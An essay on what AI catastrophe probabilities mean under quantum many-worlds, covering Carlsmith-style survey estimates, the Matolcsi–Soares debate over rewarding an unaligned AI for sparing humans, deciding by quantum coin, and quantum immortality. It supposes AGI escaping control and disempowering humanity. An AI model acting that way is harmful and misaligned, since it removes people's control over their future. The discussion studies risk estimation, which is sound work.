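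Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness comes from the choice of which digits of π to bet on. Suppose each bet pays the digit minus 4.5, the average of the digits from 0 to 9. If people choose positions without regard to the digits there, the average payout over many bets should be zero. But someone who knows π well could choose only positions where the digit is 1, for an average payout of −3.5. Albrecht and Phillips argue that fair bets therefore require the positions to be uncorrelated with the digits, and that quantum noise provides this lack of correlation through the neurons of the person choosing or through a device such as a roulette wheel.

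This is a good reason not to bet against a stranger who picked the position after looking up the digits, but it doesn't make the 10% a share of branches. Once someone has chosen the position, the digit is 7 in either all future branches or none. Quantum noise could have led them to choose a different position, but a person who picks the millionth digit because a million is a round number would probably do so in nearly every branch.

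The bets can also be fair without any random choice. Suppose someone bets on each of the first million decimal digits of π in order. Each digit from 0 to 9 appears 100,000 times, to within half a percent, so assigning each a probability of 10% would be very well calibrated. This looks like the counterexample Albrecht and Phillips asked for. They could object that a person still has to decide to start at the beginning, but that decision doesn't require quantum noise.

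Assigning 10% to each possible value of an unknown digit of π breaks the rules of standard probability theory, which gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1. The LessWrong commenter who described worlds as programs says that ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't strictly cover this kind of "logical uncertainty". This is a real gap in the theory, but people who can't calculate the digit still need some way to bet on it.

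Even if Albrecht and Phillips are right about π, their theory doesn't apply to most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe. They distinguish the probability of data given a theory, P(D|T), from a scientist's initial credence in the theory, P(T). They state that their paper covers only the first. They call the initial credence "a personal choice" and a state of mind, not a description of randomness in a physical system.

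Ben's figures of 0.98 and 0.02 are probabilities of catastrophe given each theory about alignment, and they could be quantum. The even odds between the theories are his initial credence, which Albrecht and Phillips explicitly exclude from their claim. His overall figure of 0.5 therefore isn't a quantum probability even on their view.

They also argue that science aims to collect enough good data that people's initial credences no longer affect the result. After a few thousand tosses of a coin of unknown bias, for example, people who began with very different opinions will nearly agree. Nobody has comparable data on whether superintelligent systems turn against people, so initial credences still strongly affect any estimate of p(doom).

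### Low-risk and high-risk worlds in a real model

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, tries to estimate how likely we are to live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. In the catastrophe it considers, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, gets out of control and permanently disempowers humanity. The estimate assumes that someone builds AGI, and it sets no deadline for the catastrophe.

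The essay adapts the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model, in which catastrophe requires six steps. In the essay's survey, 42 people estimated the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
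| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| The problem grows until AGI permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations to show how much the answers varied. Each simulation multiplied six answers, one picked at random for each question, so it could combine one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about everything else.

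Low answers have a larger effect on the product than high ones. Six answers of 60% give a risk of 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% reduces the risk to 0.8%, but changing one to 100% raises the risk only to 7.8%. Many simulations therefore produced a very low risk and a few produced a very high one.

According to the essay, about 38% of simulations fell in the lowest-risk group, about another 13% gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Readers discussing the essay cite somewhat different figures: a 33.2% probability that we live in a world where the risk is under 1%, and a 7.6% probability that we live in one where it is over 35%.

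The essay's headline estimate of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated odds. To calculate it, we convert each probability p into odds of p / (1 − p), multiply the odds from all n simulations, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability. Very small risks lower this mean much more than they lower an ordinary average.

One reader objected that fair betting odds should follow the ordinary average of the probabilities instead of the geometric mean of the odds. Suppose a bet has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and both are equally likely. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The ordinary average is 25%, so the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would imply an average loss of about $11. But over a thousand such bets, a person would win about 250 and come out roughly $5,000 ahead.

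The objection is right, and it follows from the rule that credence should equal expected chance. If the simulated risks are possible values of the chance of catastrophe, the right credence is their ordinary average. The reader put this average at 9.65%, although independent draws for the six steps should give an average close to the product, 18.7%. Either figure is at least six times the headline estimate.

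A geometric mean is easier to defend for combining forecasts from several people with similar evidence, and the reader agreed that it can be reasonable there. The essay's author replied that neither average was clearly better in principle in this case, and that the spread of results mattered more than any single figure.

But the spread comes from differences between the respondents, whose answers were already credences that could combine fixed unknowns with things that vary between reruns. So the spread doesn't show how likely different rerun fractions are. If all 42 people had given the same six answers, every simulation would have produced the same risk, even if they were all deeply unsure how hard alignment is.

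To get a rerun fraction from the model, we would have to decide which steps have the same result in every rerun. Suppose, for simplicity, that the average answers are the right credences, and that any step that varies between reruns happens in a share of them equal to its average answer. The second step, whether aligned systems are harder to build, is the most plausible fixed unknown. The other five steps have a combined probability of 25.7%.

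| Steps that are the same in every rerun | Possible rerun fractions | Credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Only the second | 0% or 25.7% | 18.7% |
| All six | 0% or 100% | 18.7% |

The survey answers fit all three rows equally well. To choose between them, the author would have needed to ask respondents how much of their uncertainty about each step would remain if they knew every fact that is already settled.

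## Whether the difference affects what to do

Ana and Ben both put the probability of catastrophe at 50%, so they should accept the same bets on it. It is less clear that they should put the same effort into preventing it. If nearly all branches will have the same outcome, one person's work may seem pointless.

### Seventy-five coin tosses

Matolcsi (2024) proposed in the LessWrong post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that if humanity survives, it should reward AIs that spare humans, so that an AI that has taken over in another branch has a reason to spare them too. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, doubted that humanity in the surviving branches would have enough resources to reward AIs for sparing it in the doomed ones.

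Matolcsi's post quotes an earlier comment in which Soares pointed out that thinking there is a 20% chance of success is "not the same as thinking that 20% of Everett branches" succeed from here. He guessed that the outcome was "grossly overdetermined", meaning that the random events still to come are very unlikely to change it. In the thread under the post, he added that we don't yet know what the outcome will be. We don't know, for example, how easily arguments sway the public, or how sensibly governments would respond if public opinion shifted.

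Soares said it wouldn't be shocking if the ratio of doomed to surviving branches were around 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²². A surviving share of 2⁻⁷⁵ is the probability that 75 fair coins all land heads. He chose 75 because, at that ratio, survivors who gave up everything in their universe could get only about one star for the doomed, not because he had estimated the odds of survival. If a population had come nowhere near solving alignment, he guessed that those same people would survive in a far smaller share of branches.

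His very rough rule of thumb was that luck would have to supply about as much information as people still lack to specify a safe AI. For example, if people need a 75-digit binary code and toss a coin for each digit, they will get it right in only 2⁻⁷⁵ of branches.

But luck doesn't have to supply the missing knowledge. Matolcsi suggested that a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip development, or that El Salvador might legalise experiments in genetic enhancement that turned out to work. The surviving share is at least the share that survives by the most likely route, so a share of 2⁻⁷⁵ requires every route to be extraordinarily unlikely. Suppose eight particular company heads each have an independent 1 in 500 chance of dying in a given year. The probability that all eight die that year is about 2.6 × 10⁻²², or about ten times 2⁻⁷⁵. With a deadline of September 2036, an accident that only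 delayed powerful AI until 2037 would also count as survival. A surviving share as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ therefore seems hard to believe starting from today, though it is much easier to believe once a hostile superintelligent system has started to act.

### Births, illnesses and one person's work

Matolcsi asked why anyone who believed the outcome was so overdetermined would work on AI safety, when they could earn money to donate for malaria bed nets. Soares replied by asking whether someone who lived in a fully deterministic universe, and didn't know whether it would survive, would give up on it merely because its fate was already determined.

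A low probability of AI catastrophe across quantum branches is no reason to work less on safety. A driver who approaches a red light brakes in practically every branch, so collisions have almost no weight, but only because the driver brakes. Humanity might likewise survive in nearly every branch because thousands of people work hard on safety in nearly every branch.

Matolcsi then turned to Soares's own existence, which does vary between branches because quantum events determined that he was conceived instead of a less able sibling. Matolcsi argued that if all the quantum events of the past 50 years can change the probability of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then Soares's life's work can't change it by more than that.

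We can check this with a little algebra. Suppose an event happens in a share q of branches and raises the probability of survival there by d. Survivors then make up at least q × d of all branches. If the total surviving share is s, it follows that

d ≤ s / q

A similar limit applies if nearly all branches survive, because the branches without the event must then contain the extra catastrophes.

If a quantum event with even odds had decided whether Soares or a hypothetical sibling was born, q would be 1/2. With s at 2⁻⁷⁵, his existence could then raise the probability of survival by at most 2⁻⁷⁴. The real q is far smaller, because many other sperm could have reached the egg first. If q is one in a hundred million, the limit rises to about 2⁻⁴⁸. Matolcsi's argument works better if it concerns the birth of anyone equally useful, which is much more common than the birth of Soares.

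Soares agreed that small events have a large influence over 50 years, since they can change which people make up much of the population. He thought it much more plausible that 75 lucky coin tosses would fail to save us if they had only a few years to take effect.

Matolcsi extended the argument to a single year by using illness, which takes effect much faster than births do. He estimated that an important person in the field has at least a 0.1% chance each year of dying, becoming seriously ill or losing their career to a scandal, while smaller misfortunes set people back by weeks or months. He concluded that a branch at the 90th percentile of luck would contain about 0.01 more years of work like Soares's than a typical branch. If only 2⁻⁷⁵ of all branches survive, the surviving share among the luckiest tenth can be at most ten times that, or about 2⁻⁷². If 0.01 years of work adds at most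 2⁻⁷² to the surviving share, a full year adds at most about 2⁻⁶⁵. Matolcsi gave a looser limit of 2⁻⁶², which is still less than one in a quintillion.

Reducing the risk to the eight billion people now alive by 2⁻⁶² would save about two billionths of a life in expectation. Matolcsi allowed that the work could still be worthwhile because the stakes are astronomical, but he thought Soares would do better to work on malaria if the surviving share were 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

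Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, started instead from one person's effect on the risk. He supposed that Soares is 35, and that an AI takeover would be one in ten billion more likely if Soares had never existed. One bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago could have produced somebody equally useful, so one bit can change the risk by about one in ten billion, or 2⁻³³. Seventy-five bits should be able to change it by at least as much, and 2⁻³³ is vastly larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

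Greenblatt also gave a version that goes back only ten years. About ten bits might spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work. If his working life lasts 20 years, that week is worth roughly a thousandth of one in ten billion, or one in ten trillion. Branches with those ten lucky bits have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, so survivors would make up at least about 10⁻¹⁶ of all branches, which is more than three million times 2⁻⁷⁵.

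The limit on d is sound, and it applies to anything that chance often adds or removes, such as a week of one person's work. It barely constrains what large groups can achieve. No plausible run of illnesses would stop every safety researcher in the world at once, so q for that event is tiny and s / q sets no useful limit. The commenter mattmacdermott compared this to voting, where a single vote almost never changes the result but many votes together can. In a world where the outcome is settled by a wide margin, someone who counts only the direct effects of their own work should accept Matolcsi's conclusion, but someone who thinks of themselves as choosing for everyone who reasons as they do need not accept it.

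### A share that nobody knows

Soares eventually explained that the figure of 2⁻⁷⁵ was meant for somebody who "has seen the skies darken and has heard the thunder" of self-replicating factories, not for the same person in 2024. This claim is narrower than his earlier comment about overdetermination, which concerned the present. Asked about the present again, he agreed that the surviving share is well above 2⁻⁷⁵ in some of the worlds he found plausible. For worlds where Earth is doomed, his best guess was that saving it would take more than 75 lucky quantum events, starting from the present, though he hadn't thought about this in detail.

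Another commenter, Ben Pace, suspected that the participants were confusing the actual ratio between quantum worlds with their uncertainty about that ratio. He was right that these are different, and the effect of an action is different again. To decide what to do, a person needs the effect of an action in each world that might be actual, averaged over their credences in those worlds:

average effect = Σ Cr(wᵢ) × (share of catastrophe in wᵢ without the action − share with it)

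Greenblatt's one in ten billion is an average of this kind. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the outcome is close and that, if it is, Soares's existence reduces the risk by one in a hundred million. In the other 99% of cases, the outcome is so lopsided that he makes practically no difference. The average is then one in ten billion, but the actual share is 99% likely to be practically zero. Greenblatt himself called his argument a bit messy because the question was about the actual branches, and he had averaged over facts that might make Soares very helpful or not helpful at all.

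His argument therefore shows only that nobody can be certain of a surviving share as small as 2⁻⁷⁵ and also believe that one person's existence changes the risk by one in ten billion. It doesn't show that the share is larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Matolcsi's charge of inconsistency also fails, because Soares wasn't certain. He called the outcome "probably" overdetermined, and said that worlds where survival is sensitive to his choices are "the ones that render my choices meaningful".

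Matolcsi's comparison with malaria is still a fair test, because the average number of lives saved can be too small to justify the work. If a life's work reduces the risk of extinction by one in ten billion, it saves 0.8 of a life on average among the eight billion people now alive. A donor who buys bed nets can easily save more, so a case for AI safety at those odds has to rely on future generations. If we instead give a 1% credence to the outcome being close, and the same work would reduce the risk by one in a million in that case, it saves 80 lives on average.

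### The same credence with different returns

The returns to effort can vary considerably in the model where catastrophe happens if the world's precautions fall short. Suppose an action would add 0.01s to those precautions, where s is again the standard deviation from random events. Ana knows that half of all branches end in catastrophe, so for her the average surplus is 0. Ben thinks the share is either 2% or 98%. Two more forecasters, Cara and Dan, also have a credence of 50%.

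| Forecaster | Belief about the average surplus | Credence in catastrophe | Average reduction in risk from the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | It is 0 | 50% | 1 in 250 |
| Ben | 2.05s or −2.05s, equally likely | 50% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Cara | 9.88s or −9.88s, equally likely | 50% | 1 in 4 × 10²³ |
| Dan | A bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 10s | 50% | 1 in 2,500 |

Cara is certain that the odds are about 2⁷⁵ to 1, though she doesn't know in which direction. Matolcsi's argument applies to her, and she should buy bed nets unless she cares enormously about future generations. Dan also thinks the outcome is probably settled, and he puts the chance that the odds are at least as lopsided as Cara believes at about 32%. But he allows that the surplus could be close to zero, so his estimate of the average good done by the same action is nearly as high as Ben's. Soares's hedged comments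 fit Dan much better than Cara.

Now suppose that random events have no effect on the outcome, so every branch ends the same way. Someone whose credence about the surplus follows a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation s would again have 50% credence in catastrophe, and for them the action would reduce the risk by 1 in 250, as it does for Ana. In Ana's case the action slightly lowers the share of branches that end in catastrophe, while in the deterministic case it probably does nothing but has a 1 in 250 chance of saving everyone.

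For someone who wants to reduce the probability of catastrophe, it doesn't matter in itself whether their doubt comes from chance or from ignorance. The returns to their effort depend on how likely the surplus is to be close to zero, allowing for both chance and ignorance. That likelihood can't be worked out from a credence of 50% or from a branch share.

### When it pays to find out first

Chance and ignorance do differ in what research can achieve. Suppose that catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units, and that halting AI development would prevent it at a loss of 30. Ana and Ben should both halt, since carrying on has an expected loss of 50. Now suppose they could first find out whether alignment is hard. Ana would halt whatever the answer, since it wouldn't change her credence. Ben would halt if alignment was hard, but if it was easy he would carry on with a 2% risk of catastrophe, an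 expected loss of 2. His expected loss would fall from 30 to 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2 = 16, so the answer is worth 14 units to him and nothing to Ana. If Ana's doubt is about a treaty vote, she can only wait for the vote or try to influence it.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts a real example from 1946, when physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They concluded it would not. The answer was the same in every branch, so luck could not have changed it, but the calculation was still worth doing because people could have refrained from building the bomb if the answer had been yes.

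The designers of Castle Bravo, a bomb the United States tested in 1954, were wrong about another fact of this kind. They believed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would be inert. They expected a 6-megaton explosion and got 15 megatons, and the fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Rerunning the test with the same bomb would have given much the same result every time, but better knowledge of lithium-7 could have prevented the surprise.

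### Is p(doom) fatalistic?

If p(doom) is a fixed share of reruns or branches, it can sound like something to measure rather than change. Asked for his own figure, Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the concept "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices people can still make, some of which would make doom almost inevitable and others extremely unlikely. He became frustrated with the term after routinely hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as though their own choices had no effect. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* similarly complains that because the figure doesn't depend on any particular response to the danger, people may treat it as a constant of nature, like the Planck constant.

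The complaint is fairer against some speakers than others. Most people can barely change the risk on their own, so their credence is almost the same whatever they decide to do. They can sensibly give one number, just as they can forecast an election in which they will vote. But when the head of an AI company puts the risk at 25%, they are partly forecasting their own conduct, and listeners need to know what the figure would be if the company slowed down.

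A forecast can also affect the choices it is about. Two companies might each be willing to slow down if it expected the other to. If both announce that a race is inevitable, each gives the other a reason to race. Someone may also give a low p(doom), such as 5%, because they expect governments to recognise the danger and act, while a listener takes it to mean that nobody needs to act.

People are less likely to become fatalistic about a probability when it is presented as a credence than when it is presented as a fraction of reruns or branches. A credence is clearly someone's opinion, and people are used to revising opinions when plans change. A fraction of reruns or branches sounds like a fact settled before anyone made a decision, and on the many-worlds view the whole tree of branches may indeed be fixed.

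But people's choices help determine the fraction. Suppose governments impose strict controls on AI in 80% of reruns, and catastrophe follows in 5% of the reruns with controls and 30% of those without. The overall fraction is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 10%. If officials tended to conclude from a figure of 10% that controls are futile, governments might impose them in only 20% of reruns, and the fraction would be 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 25%. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, and only the officials differ. Neither fraction gives the officials a reason to stop deliberating, because each already includes the results of their deliberation, just as the tiny share of branches with a collision already includes the effect of the driver's decision to brake.

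Fatalism is the further claim that the fraction would be the same whatever people did. Nielsen argues against a version of this, the view that technologies arrive almost inevitably, sometimes even on schedule. He accepts that it might be true of simple technologies. But he argues that the number of possible designs grows exponentially as technology advances, so humanity will never invent most of them, and people's ideas and institutions influence which ones it does invent. This is a good argument that technology as a whole could develop in many ways, but it is weaker for a particular technology that several well-funded companies are trying to build.

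The ozone layer is a better precedent for changing the outcome. Nielsen says the hole in it was one of the dangers that worried him when he was young, and he credits the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the chemicals responsible, with largely dealing with the problem. A 1985 estimate of the risk would have had to include the chance of such a treaty. Negotiators would have learned more from separate estimates of the damage with a treaty and without one.

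Separate figures for AI would be more useful for the same reason, but we can't get them just by sorting reruns into those with controls and those without. Suppose companies develop a dangerous design in half of all reruns and a safer one in the other half. Controls cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20% for the dangerous design and from 4% to 2% for the safer one. The dangerous design alarms governments, so they impose controls in 90% of the reruns with that design but only 10% of the others. Catastrophe then occurs in about 18% of the reruns with controls and about 8% of those without. The controls seem to more than double the risk, although they halve it for both designs. We have to compare reruns that differ only in whether governments impose controls to find their effect.

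## Whether it matters that some branches survive

If the many-worlds interpretation is true, humanity almost certainly survives AI in some branches, even if the branch share of catastrophe is very high. This does not imply that humanity survives in most of the branch weight or that you personally should expect to survive, though both conclusions are tempting.

Suppose humanity survives only if 20 quantum coins all land heads. Some branch is certain to contain 20 heads, but its weight is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and humanity goes extinct in all the others. Most defenders of many-worlds would give someone awaiting the tosses the same one-in-a-million chance of surviving, but believers in quantum immortality think this person should expect to survive.

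### Deciding by quantum coin

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed using quantum randomness to make important decisions, to make it more likely that at least one branch survives. For example, a large donor could let a quantum measurement decide whether to invest in OpenAI. Elon Musk could have used one, instead of a Twitter poll, to decide whether to sell $10 billion of stock. In the author's view, choosing the colour of a house this way wouldn't help, because the colour doesn't affect the risk of extinction.

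In the author's example, extinction has a probability of 50%, and splitting the timeline raises the probability that at least one branch survives from 50% to 75%. The original 50% must be a credence about a fixed unknown, because if it were a share of branches, half of them by weight would already survive.

Suppose again that methods X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of working, but that every company would normally use X. If a quantum coin flip determines the method instead, some branches survive unless both methods fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

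| Methods that work | Probability | Surviving share if everyone uses X | Surviving share with a quantum coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Only X | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Only Y | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Neither | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 50% |

The gain depends on the methods being independent. If there is an 80% chance that a single fact, such as how hard alignment is, determines whether both methods work or both fail, the coin raises the probability of at least one surviving branch to only 55%.

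The average surviving share is 50% with or without the coin, so the coin doesn't make anyone safer, as the author acknowledged. One commenter compared the proposal to betting $50 on red and $50 on black at roulette instead of $100 on red.

The same commenter pointed out that spreading the outcomes across branches also makes a catastrophe in some of them more likely. Suppose that one of two options, speeding up AI research or slowing it down, has a 98% risk of catastrophe, the other is safe, and nobody knows which is which. Picking one option then carries a 49% risk. Deciding by a quantum coin flip guarantees that half of the branches are safe, but makes a catastrophe in the other half 98% likely.

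The 75% figure also relies on the assumption that every branch would use X if nobody tossed a coin. But chance events would lead companies to choose Y in some branches anyway. Even if those branches had a millionth of the weight, the probability that at least one branch survives would already be 75%. The coin would only change how much weight survives. If only Y works, the surviving share would rise from a millionth to a half, and if only X works, it would fall from nearly 1 to a half.

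Commenters made a similar objection. One argued that there are already so many branches that one more split, which at most doubles their number, is astronomically unlikely to decide whether any survive. Another noted that molecular noise already changes people's genes, and with them the course of history. The author had replied that natural quantum events rarely affect large outcomes, so most existing branches would share the same fate. But the author later added a note to the post, citing both comments and saying they were "no longer as excited" about the idea.

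Another commenter defended randomness for a different reason. If saving the world takes 500 units of progress and we expect to make 100, doubling our progress would not save it, and a 1% chance of 501 units is better than a guarantee of 409. This is a good argument for taking risks when we are losing, but the gamble helps because it raises the average chance of survival. Any gamble with the same odds would help as much, quantum or not.

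### A sure mixture or a gamble

Deciding by quantum coin could still be worthwhile if a guaranteed mixture of good and bad branches is better than a gamble with the same average. An example is the choice between a future in which exactly half of the branches, by weight, survive and one in which either all or none survive, with equal credence in each.

Among the possible rules that Kent describes for valuing branches, one takes account of how outcomes in different branches compare. A simple version gives survival a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0. If a share s of the weight survives, the value of the whole is

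V = s + c × s × (1 − s)

The last term is largest when half the weight survives and is zero when all or none of it does. The sure mixture is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.25c, while the gamble is worth 0.5 on average. A person prefers the mixture if their c is positive, prefers the gamble if it is negative, and is indifferent if it is zero.

In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, Greaves (2003) defends an attitude that makes c zero. She argues that a person who knows she is about to split has nothing left to be uncertain about, and should care about each of her future selves in proportion to its branch weight. Weighting also avoids an absurd result described by Sean Carroll, that if every branch counted equally, the best way to do good would be to keep measuring atoms, because each measurement would create more worlds. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May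 Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Vinding likewise doubts that many-worlds makes value grow exponentially over time.

The case for a positive c starts with a student who prefers physics to history but likes both. In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga suggested that such a student might most prefer to study physics in half of the branches and history in the other half. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, replies that the version who gets history could switch to physics without harming the version already studying it. If all the versions who got history would switch, the student's plan conflicts with the student's later preferences, which Wallace considers irrational. If they would rather keep history because a fair process chose it, then history chosen that way is a better outcome for them, and ordinary weighting can account for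 it.

Kent disagrees. He says he can consistently want the world to contain future copies of himself as a king and as a beggar, even though he knows the beggar would try to become a king. He also suggests that societies could settle political disputes by developing differently in different branches. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) objects more broadly to rules of rationality like Wallace's. It argues that some people who break the rules will succeed in some branches, and that defenders of the rules can't reply that following them makes success more probable until they have explained what probability means.

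Wallace's point is a practical problem for the quantum coin even if Kent is right that the preference is rational. If people come to think method X is slightly more likely to work than method Y, those in the Y branches will want to switch to X, and if they do, all the branches will depend on the same method again. Kent's examples also involve variety in how people live, whereas the only variety an extinct branch adds is that nobody lives in it.

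A better reason to prefer the mixture is that it ensures something survives. The person who proposed the quantum coin compared this to a trolley problem in which the hostages are your own family, where you might want to save as many as possible but also care a little about saving at least one. But some branches almost certainly survive anyway, so this reason adds little in practice.

The case for a negative c is that the mixture guarantees victims. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) imagines losing his right leg to a shark and going to a clinic that promises to replace it. The surgeons copy his whole body and give him a leg from the copy, who wakes up with no legs in another ward. Price finds this disturbing even if the other ward is in a branch of very low weight. He argues that in a single world we can ignore an unlucky possible person because we are confident they won't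 exist. In many-worlds the person does exist, so Price asks why a low weight should reduce our concern.

He suggests that we should not knowingly let any of our future selves fall below some minimum just to bring modest benefits to the others. Wallace answers that people can treat suffering as extremely bad and still weight it by branch. But refusing to accept any suffering, however low its weight, would break one of his axioms, which rules out infinitely bad outcomes. Such a refusal would also be impossible to live by, because every action has terrible results in some branch. *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) gives the example of a smartphone that turns into something resembling a salamander by a quantum accident. It treats such futures as too improbable to consider when rolling a die, but adds that they may still raise moral problems because they actually exist.

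Inequality is another possible reason for a negative c. *Inequality Penalty*, a summary of Carroll's views, concludes that people who care about equality, or are merely averse to risk, should make different decisions if many-worlds is true. A commenter on the summary asks why inequality would matter between groups that can never observe each other. People in different branches cannot envy each other or share resources, which removes two of the usual reasons for wanting equality.

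Neither side has shown that a rational person must prefer the mixture or the gamble. But the argument about guaranteed victims is also weak in practice. Whatever anyone does, some branches almost certainly survive and some almost certainly end in catastrophe. Our decisions can change the weight of each outcome, so weighting the branches is the most useful approach to those decisions.

### Quantum immortality

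The usual thought experiment involves a gun connected to a particle in a superposition, as in *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020). Each measurement either fires the gun, killing the person in front of it, or leaves them unharmed, and the gun then resets. If the two results have equal weight, then after ten rounds the person is alive in a branch with a weight of 1/1,024 and dead in all the others.

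Nobody experiences being dead, so the person can only ever observe survival. Some supporters of many-worlds, including the physicist Max Tegmark, conclude that the person should expect to survive every round. *Ethics in Many Worlds* asks whether, if so, people should play for even the smallest reward.

Turchin and Miller (2025) apply the idea to AI by asking what people who believe in quantum immortality, but think AI will kill everyone, should expect to save them. *Quantum immortality* poses a similar question about a sleeper who lives only if a guess at a digit of π was right (1 in 10) or seven quantum coins all land heads (1 in 128).

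Ordinary reasoning again gives a sleeper who survives 93% confidence in their guess. Suppose 1,280 sleepers on different planets each guess a different digit. About 128 guess correctly and live in all their branches. The other 1,152 each live in 1/128 of their branches, by weight, which adds the equivalent of 9 more survivors. Correct guessers therefore make up 128/137 of the surviving weight, or 93%.

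The answer changes if every sleeper is certain to experience survival. The 1,152 who guessed wrongly will then also wake up, so waking up is no evidence about the guess. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it was right is still

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

and the coins are the more likely explanation. The disagreement is about whether to count the people who went to sleep or the weight of those who wake up.

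*Quantum immortality* also considers the possibility that sleepers who are sure they will survive could work out in advance what they would believe on waking, and so become 93% confident in their guess before going to sleep. But they would then be 93% confident in whichever digit they guessed, without having learned anything about π.

| Reasoning | Confidence in the guess before sleep | Confidence on waking |
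|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 93% |
| Survival is certain and tells you nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Survival is certain and counts as evidence in advance | 93% | 93% |

To apply this to AI, replace the correct guess with the possibility that AI is much less dangerous than it seems, and the coins with a lucky escape. Suppose someone is 10% confident that AI is safe, and otherwise expects humanity to survive in only 1/128 of the branches. Their credence in catastrophe is about 89%. If they are alive in 2036, they should then be 93% confident, by ordinary reasoning, that AI was safe. If instead they were certain to experience survival, they should still think there is a 90% chance that AI was dangerous and they were lucky. The reasoning in the last row of the table would let them become 93% confident today that AI is safe, just by considering their own future.

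Turchin and Miller suggest that the survival of some branches could affect investments and reputations. Investors benefit from a long-term investment only if they survive, so they want to know what the world will be like if they do. If they survive because AI never became very powerful, shares in a company like Microsoft may do less well than if AI became powerful and humanity got lucky. People who care about their reputation might also be more willing to warn about AI if a lucky escape would prove them right.

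In *Quantum immortality*, Turchin also discusses a "future anthropic shadow", the idea that people who will survive a future disaster may already see events that help them survive it. A war over Taiwan, for instance, could reduce the supply of AI chips. He admits it isn't clear how future survival could influence the present.

Hindsight alone could create the appearance of such an influence. Suppose a war happens in 10% of branches, and humanity survives in 10% of the branches with a war but only 1% of those without. Survivors who remember a war have a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and those who don't have 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. More than half of the survivors would look back on a war, but its probability today is still 10%.

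### Why the survivors may be no comfort

Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, argues that belief in quantum immortality confuses the proportion of living observers who survived with the total amount of conscious experience. After a round with the quantum gun, everyone who can still observe anything is alive, so that proportion is 100%. But the surviving branch has only half the original weight and gains none from the branch where the person died, so the total amount of conscious experience has fallen by half.

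Mallah compares this to a universe so large that many planets contain exact copies of the same person. If all the copies play Russian roulette with ordinary revolvers that fire half the time, half of them die. The survivors don't make the game any safer for those who die. Mallah then imagines that the shots kill slowly. For several minutes, unharmed and dying copies both exist, and the game has obviously gone badly for the dying ones. He argues that instant death would not be better, since the survivors would be in exactly the same position either way.

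Mallah also denies that surviving the gun is evidence for many-worlds. If 200 people out of 10 billion play one round, about 100 should survive whether there is one world or many, so surviving favours neither view.

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the belief against several other critics. David Papineau argues that believers wrongly apply the survivor's certainty after the experiment to the person beforehand, whose probability of survival is only 50%. Carroll argues that the branches where we die are as much part of our future as the others, and that a surviving version does not compensate the versions who die.

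The defence is that "What should I expect?" can have two meanings. It can mean "What will happen?", which depends on all the branches and their weights, or "What will I experience?", which depends only on the branches where I am alive. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that physics cannot settle which of these a person should care about for selfish purposes. To support the second, it imagines a society that has lasted for over 20 years even though its fusion reactors should, in theory, destroy the universe within minutes. It predicts that people there would eventually stop expecting to die.

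Survivors may well feel this way, but nobody else would be left to ask. It is also reasonable to ask what I will experience if I survive, but the answer would include survival even if there were only one world, so we can't infer from it how likely survival is or how hard we should try to secure it. This selfish question also leaves out almost everything at stake in extinction. If people survive in 1/128 of the branches by weight, AI kills eight billion people in the other 127/128, and a believer in quantum immortality has the same reason as anyone else to care about them.

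The defence also covers only deaths that come without warning, at the moment the branches divide. An AI catastrophe could take months. People in the doomed branches would then see it coming, as Mallah's dying copies do, and could not assume they were among the survivors.

Quantum immortality wouldn't guarantee a good life. *Quantum immortality* mentions the possibility of ageing forever without being able to die. Similarly, if AI kills everyone but you, the branch has technically avoided human extinction, but very little of what people hope to save is left.
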